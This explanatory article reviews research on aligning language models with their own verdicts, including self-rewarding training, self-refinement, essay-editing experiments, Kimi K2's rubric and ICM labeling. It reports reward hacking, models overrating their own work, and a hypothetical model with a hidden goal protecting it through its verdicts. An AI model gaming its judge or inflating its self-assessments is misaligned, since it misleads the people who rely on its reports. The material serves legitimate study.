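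## Can a model's own verdicts be used to align it?

Developers sometimes train a model on a judge's verdicts despite the judge's biases, because alignment largely concerns qualities that no program can check, such as honesty, tact and avoiding harm.

### The training loop

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces many human ratings with a written list of principles. A language model comments on answers and revises them, and developers train a reward model on the resulting data. They then keep the reward model fixed and use it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning.

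Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, dropped the separate reward model. They argue that a fixed one limits training because it can't improve along with the model. In their method, the model being trained also scores the answers:

1. Write a new request and have the model draft four answers to it.
2. Have the same model score each answer out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Do this three times and average the scores.
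3. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, unless their scores are equal.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, then start again with the updated model.

For a request $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

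where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss compares both probabilities with the starting model's.

The formula uses only the order of the two scores, so at the start of a round, a pair with scores of 4.00 and 3.67 has the same weight as a pair with scores of 5 and 0. Yet a gap of 0.33 can arise because one of the three readings was one point lower.

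### Three rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues started with the base model Llama 2 70B. In the first round, they fine-tuned it on human data only, using 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The next two rounds used the loop, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
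|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments. On 256 requests, GPT-4 rated the third model's answer better than the second's 47.7% of the time and worse 12.5% of the time, with ties for the rest. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend.

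Longer answers may explain some of the improvement. The third model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the first's, and judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. The small human comparison doesn't rule this out, because people can also prefer longer answers. Scores on mathematics and factual questions fell slightly, so the model's answers became more appealing without becoming more accurate on these tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to training requests that had little to do with such questions.

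The model's improvement as a judge came mostly from human-checked examples of judging. Before training on them, an early version agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples added 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training added only 3.0 more. The test used answers written by people, so it did not measure whether the model overrated its own answers, which are the ones it judges during self-training. The wording of the judging prompt mattered more than the training. With a different five-point prompt, the same early version agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time.

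The process also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, whose comparisons of saved versions determined when training stopped. Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds in one setting, and they expect the improvement to level off. They did not test for reward hacking, which they leave to future work.

### Bigger selections, bigger overestimates

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the selection step of this loop in *Pride and Prejudice*. Three open models translated sentences from Yoruba into English and scored their own translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (no errors). Xu and colleagues estimated the true quality with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one, and converted its scores to the same scale. They defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the translations.

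| Candidates per sentence | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

A model can't give a score above 0, so an average overestimate of 20.9 means the true scores averaged −20.9 or lower. Llama 2 was choosing translations that it rated nearly perfect but that were close to the bottom of the scale.

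A chosen translation can be better than average and still overrated, so these figures don't show that selection made the translations worse. The bias can also grow without any favouritism, because the winner's curse produces this growth even when a judge's errors are random. Whatever the cause, the training pairs will contain more of what the judge overrates, and drawing more candidates makes this worse.

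### Self-refinement

The same problem appears without any training in self-refinement, where a model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it in response. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the model kept a new version only if it scored that version higher than the old one.

In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. Its first translation described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation described "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 scored this version 0, the score for a perfect translation, but the human rater still scored it −11.

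For each of three models, a graduate student rated 50 translations from before refinement and 50 from after ten rounds, and found no measurable improvement for any model. The models' overestimates of their own work grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

Random error could account for part of this growth too. Suppose every draft is equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the system keeps a revision only when it scores higher, the score after ten revisions will be, on average, about 4.8 points above the first draft's.

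Another test by Xu and colleagues is harder to explain by chance. They took 100 translations from a separate system and asked each model to reword them in its own style, without trying to improve them. The reworded versions were worse, but the models scored them higher. By an automatic measure, the ten-round revisions also became more fluent and easier to understand, while their accuracy stayed the same. A judge that rewards familiar or fluent wording would produce both results.

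Self-refinement worked better when models could check their work easily. In one task, models had to write a passage using about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 used all of them in only about 2% of its first drafts, but in about 20% by the fifth round. Finding a missing word is much easier than noticing that a translation has reversed the meaning of a sentence. Even on this task, the models' own estimates of their success rate rose faster than the true rate, which stopped improving after about five rounds.

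Accurate outside feedback also helped. Xu and colleagues gave the models error reports from a separate program that had access to the correct translation. The reports gave the location, type and severity of each error but no correction. All three models then improved from round to round, so they had been able to fix their mistakes but not to find them.

### Essays that only the model thinks are better

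*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studies essay editing using 23 college application essays written by real students. One copy of a model judged each essay, giving comments and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote the essay in response, for five rounds. Three human raters then scored each version using the same written criteria as the model, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

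With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above human scores and then levelled off, while human scores fell in the last round. People agreed with the judge only about spelling, grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. The essays' ideas, details and style stopped improving after one round or got worse. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but human scores rose in the later rounds, so the judge's and human scores did not move in opposite directions.

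The conversation history seems to have caused much of the inflation. When Pan and colleagues had the same model, GPT-3.5, score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. A judge that has asked for more vivid detail may raise the score because the author added some, instead of judging only whether the essay is good, as a fresh reader would.

Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see.

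| Earlier rounds visible to the judge and the author | Gap between the judge's scores and human scores, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Clear |
| 3 and 3 | Largest |
| 1 and 3, or 3 and 1 | Not statistically significant |

The total amount of context can't explain this pattern, because the gap was clear when both copies had one round of context but not when one of them had three. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies with the same context misread the criteria in the same way, so the author's changes exploit errors that the judge also makes. The evidence for this is limited because each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap may exist even where the difference wasn't significant. Hiding the history from the judge is still an easy precaution.

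In their survey of such failures, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same process in training. They argue that a model and its judge adapt to each other and often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. If so, a judge that learns along with the model is not necessarily better.

### Kimi K2 and its rubric

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used self-judging in training Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. Programs checked its answers in mathematics and code. For requests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 wrote several answers and compared them in pairs using a rubric whose criteria were clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Moonshot's staff added rules for particular kinds of request.

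Several parts of the method guard against reward hacking. The rubric forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and explaining why the answer is good, since both could sway a judge without helping the user. Moonshot also set a token limit for each type of task, and cut off and penalized answers that exceeded it. Self-rewarding training had no such limit, and its answers more than doubled in length.

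Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers while K2 was learning, so the judge regularly received evidence that didn't depend on its own opinion. The aim is for the resulting accuracy to carry over to subjective tasks, but it may not carry over fully, because a model can learn to recognise a faulty proof without learning to recognise bad advice. On a Chinese test of open-ended requests, the finished K2 won 60% to 65% of comparisons with three rival models, but this result reflects all of K2's training and doesn't measure what self-judging contributed.

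Moonshot acknowledges that the rubric may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. The rubric penalises disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and rewards a single clear answer. The penalty is meant to discourage empty phrases, but it also applies to accurate hedges. K2 may therefore overstate its certainty, much as a model trained with confidence rewards can.

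*Reward Engine* (2026), a system for AI agents that use tools, puts more of its effort into testing the judge. Before training, it tests the reward on counterexamples, cases chosen to expose scoring errors. After each repair, it reruns all the earlier cases to check that no old error has returned. It then freezes the reward while it is in use. This restores the fixed standard that self-rewarding training removed, though the tests can catch only the kinds of error that a person or program has included in them.

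### Labels that predict one another

The best results for self-supervised alignment come from a method that doesn't ask the model for separate verdicts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, argue that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and harmlessness, and that developers only need to bring them out. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. The score of a set of labels is

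$$\alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions},$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label and $\alpha$ is a constant. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others.

Suppose the examples are these four claims:

- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.
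- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.

Labeling the four claims true, false, true and false creates no contradictions, and each label makes the others easier to predict. Reversing all four labels creates no contradictions either. The correct labeling scores higher only because the model's concept of "harmless" makes it more probable.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

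1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, choose the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score goes up. If the score goes down, keep the change only with a probability that depends on the size of the drop and shrinks as the search goes on.
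5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels and measured accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
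| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels are correct answers in three of the tasks, but in the helpfulness task each is one crowdworker's opinion. ICM scored within about a point of the correct answers and slightly above the crowdworkers' labels. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time, so a model's labels can be better there than any that human raters could supply.

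ICM raises a likelihood, but it only chooses among fixed labels, so it avoids the empty and repetitive text that selecting for likelihood tends to produce. Its degenerate solution is to give every example the same label. Without the penalty for contradictions, this almost always happened on the helpfulness task, though rarely on TruthfulQA. A simple rule, that two answers can't each be better than the other, was enough to prevent it. Majority-vote training has no comparable rule against giving one answer to every question.

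*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM, debate between models and the power sampling of Karan and Du as ways of finding behaviour that is jointly probable under the pretrained model. On this view, coherence keeps a model from overfitting a few labels, and the pretrained model is the best available guide because it has learned from the largest sample of text. The paper describes the whole process as semi-supervised, since the search for coherence uses no labels but the training around it does.

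### An assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels.

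The two assistants did about equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This result is the strongest evidence that a model's own judgement can replace human ratings in training a general assistant. Unlike a self-rewarding model, the assistant trained without human labels never scored its own answers during training, because Wen and colleagues finalized the labels beforehand.

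The final scoring is the weak point because it came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not from people. Judges can favour models from their own family, so a Claude reward model might share some of the preferences in Claude 4 Sonnet's labels. Comparing the two assistants reduces this problem because both came from Claude, but the one trained on Claude's own labels could still be closer to what a Claude reward model scores highly. Human ratings of the two assistants would show whether this bias affected the result.

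Wen and colleagues also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and models did worse with them. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels worked better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes would match that understanding too. A reward model can average out random mistakes, but it will learn consistent ones as part of the concept.

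### Helpfulness, honesty and values

Most of the evidence for self-judged training concerns helpfulness and style. Self-rewarding models' answers did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4 and in a few judged by people, and K2's rubric mostly describes what makes an answer pleasant and clear. Neither the self-rewarding models' judging criteria nor K2's rubric gives a separate point for truth or safety, so a wrong answer could score highly on both if it is relevant, complete and well organised.

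The honesty results show that models can recognise true statements, which is different from making them. ICM nearly matched correct labels on TruthfulQA with a 70-billion-parameter model, but did moderately worse with an 8-billion one. This suggests that a capable model can identify common misconceptions without an answer key. It would take a separate test to find out whether an assistant trained on such labels is more truthful in conversation, admits what it doesn't know or avoids flattering its users. These qualities don't necessarily go together, since K2's rubric discourages both flattery and honest doubt.

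There is less evidence about harmlessness than might be expected, given that Constitutional AI made it the main goal in 2022. Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation of self-rewarding models, though they hope that a model whose judgement improves will catch harder safety problems in later rounds. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that the model could instead become more satisfied with answers that have not improved. The safety result for the ICM assistant is encouraging, but it is a score from one reward model.

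A model's own verdicts can't align it with values that the developers hold but the model doesn't already connect with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial preference for poems that mention the sun. When ICM labeled which of two poems was better, it did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. More realistic cases could include a hospital's rule about what to tell patients, or a community's view of what is offensive when it differs from the view in most of the text the model has read. In such cases, coherent labels would probably reflect the common view, and the coherence score would not reveal the difference.

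Wen and colleagues therefore expect people to stay involved. They propose that people write the principles, use ICM to label which answers follow them, and check that the model interprets them as intended. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that as rewards rest less on independent evidence, they become easier to exploit and their errors are more likely to be shared.

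All these methods also assume that the model's verdicts reflect what it can detect. A model with a hidden goal might instead give verdicts that protect the goal, and training on those verdicts would then reinforce it. None of the experiments on self-rewarding, self-refinement or ICM included such a model.

### Judging safety research

If AI systems are to take over parts of alignment research, they will have to judge work for which even experts have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability on proposals for AI safety experiments, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. The task is to pick the proposal the researcher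 preferred.

Other researchers would pick the same proposal about 77% of the time, by the benchmark's estimate. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models scored between about 41% and the high 50s, and the benchmark has too few pairs to distinguish any of these scores from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so strength on those tests does not guarantee good judgement of research proposals.

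Part of the difficulty is the task itself. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% with discussion and a focus on confident judgements, and rose further when pairs were chosen for a large gap in scores. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with confident experts on clear cases, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to useful research.

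The models also systematically gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on this. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found that closeness to the question drove the models' explanations 42% of the time. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

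This kind of mistake matters more in training than random error does. If developers rewarded a model for proposals that such a judge rated highly, the model could raise its reward by following the question's wording more closely, without proposing better research.

Models do much better at alignment research when they don't judge their own results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents choose and develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and used existing public benchmarks to measure the results. The best methods greatly reduced the failures and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The improvements also held on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer test conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large.
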